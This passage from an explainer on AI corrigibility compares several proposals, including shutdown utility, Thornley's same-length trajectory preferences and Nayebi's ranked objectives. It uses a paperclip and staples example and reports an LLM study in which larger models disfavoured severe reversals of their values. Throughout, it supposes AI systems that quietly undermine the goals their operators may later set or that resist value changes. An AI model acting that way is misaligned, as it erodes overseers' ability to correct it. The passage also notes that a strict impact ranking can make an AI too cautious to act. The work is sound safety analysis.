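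But it doesn't protect against D. If conversion to staples replaces shutdown, B and D both leave the operators free to convert the AI, so the conditions about correction don't favour either. The remaining condition is that the AI should otherwise pursue its normal goal, and D does that better. Holtman acknowledges that people might not survive the discovery of a loophole in an AI's original goal, and therefore recommends making that goal as safe as possible even if the AI is corrigible. Holtman's later work describes an agent that meets all five conditions but is still less corrigible than its designers would like.

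Hudson's corrigibility transformation has the same weakness, because its bonus for accepting an update doesn't depend on how well the new goal will be achieved. With a bonus of 0.1, the AI gets 100.1 from B and 101.1 from D.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley instead proposes giving an agent preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. Suppose the agent prefers making seven paperclips in a year to making five in a year, but has no preference between making seven in a year and making five in a month before shutting down. This differs from ordinary indifference, because an indifferent agent would prefer the shorter trajectory if it included one extra paperclip. Thornley's agent would still have no preference, so it has no reason to give anything up to make shutdown come earlier or later.

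But D gives a paperclip maximiser one more point than B for any given length of time, so Thornley's agent takes D. A designer could extend the idea by removing the agent's preferences between futures with and without a conversion, and having it rank the futures with a conversion by staples. D would then be better than B without a conversion and worse with one, so the agent would need a rule for comparing the two results. If that rule gave the staple case a weight above the threshold, the agent would refuse D, but again because it cared about staples.

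Nayebi ranks an AI's objectives in order, putting deference to the operators, a working off-switch, truthfulness and low impact before the AI's task. B and D can tie on deference and the off-switch, and an AI can carry out D without lying about it, so whether it takes D depends on how the designer defines impact.

Nayebi's measure of impact builds on attainable utility preservation, so the answer again depends on the auxiliary goals. If they include staples, the AI rejects D however many paperclips it would bring in. The designer doesn't have to calculate a threshold, because limiting impact always takes priority over the task. If the goals are purely random, B and D tie on expected impact and the AI takes D.

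A strict ranking can also make the AI too cautious. If any reduction in impact outranked any progress on the task, an AI that could avoid impact by waiting would never buy shares. The designer could let it ignore small impacts, but would have to decide which impacts were small enough, and a loss that seems small under the present goal may be large under a later one.

Soares and colleagues argue against adding separate penalties for deception and for building sub-agents without shutdown buttons, because the agent would still have a reason to look for harmful behaviour that the penalties don't cover. They compare this approach to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread. Their objection also applies to a penalty for D. An AI that gave staples no weight would still gain from any other option that destroyed Staples United for an extra paperclip, as long as the penalty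 didn't cover that option.

### Whether language models accept changes to their values

Language models have no written utility function, so researchers have to infer their values from their choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers repeated questions with the order of the outcomes swapped. They used 500 outcomes and estimated each model's utilities from its answers.

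To study corrigibility, Mazeika and colleagues added descriptions of futures in which a model's preferences had reversed. For example, a model that preferred the parrot to property rights might have to evaluate a future in which it preferred property rights. They counted a reversal as more severe when the model's current utilities for the two outcomes were further apart. They then measured how closely severity matched how much the model disliked the reversal.

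Larger models were more opposed to severe reversals. We would expect this from the argument about present aims, since an agent that judges a change of values by its current values has more to lose from a larger change. But the models were only answering questions about imagined futures, and Mazeika and colleagues say the results don't show that the models actively resisted changes to their values. The models, which include GPT-4o, date from early 2025 or before, so the pattern may not hold for the much more capable models that have replaced them.

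A model that accepted every reversal wouldn't necessarily be safe either. An agent with utility indifference wouldn't object to a change of values, but it would still choose D. Researchers could measure a model's concern for later values by offering it a fixed gain by its present values, paired with a loss by values its operators might give it later, and increasing the loss until it refused. A model that first refused when the loss was 99 times the gain would be giving the later values a weight of 1 in 100. Researchers would have to repeat the test with different possible values, because a model might protect staples and still give no weight to something else its operators came to want.
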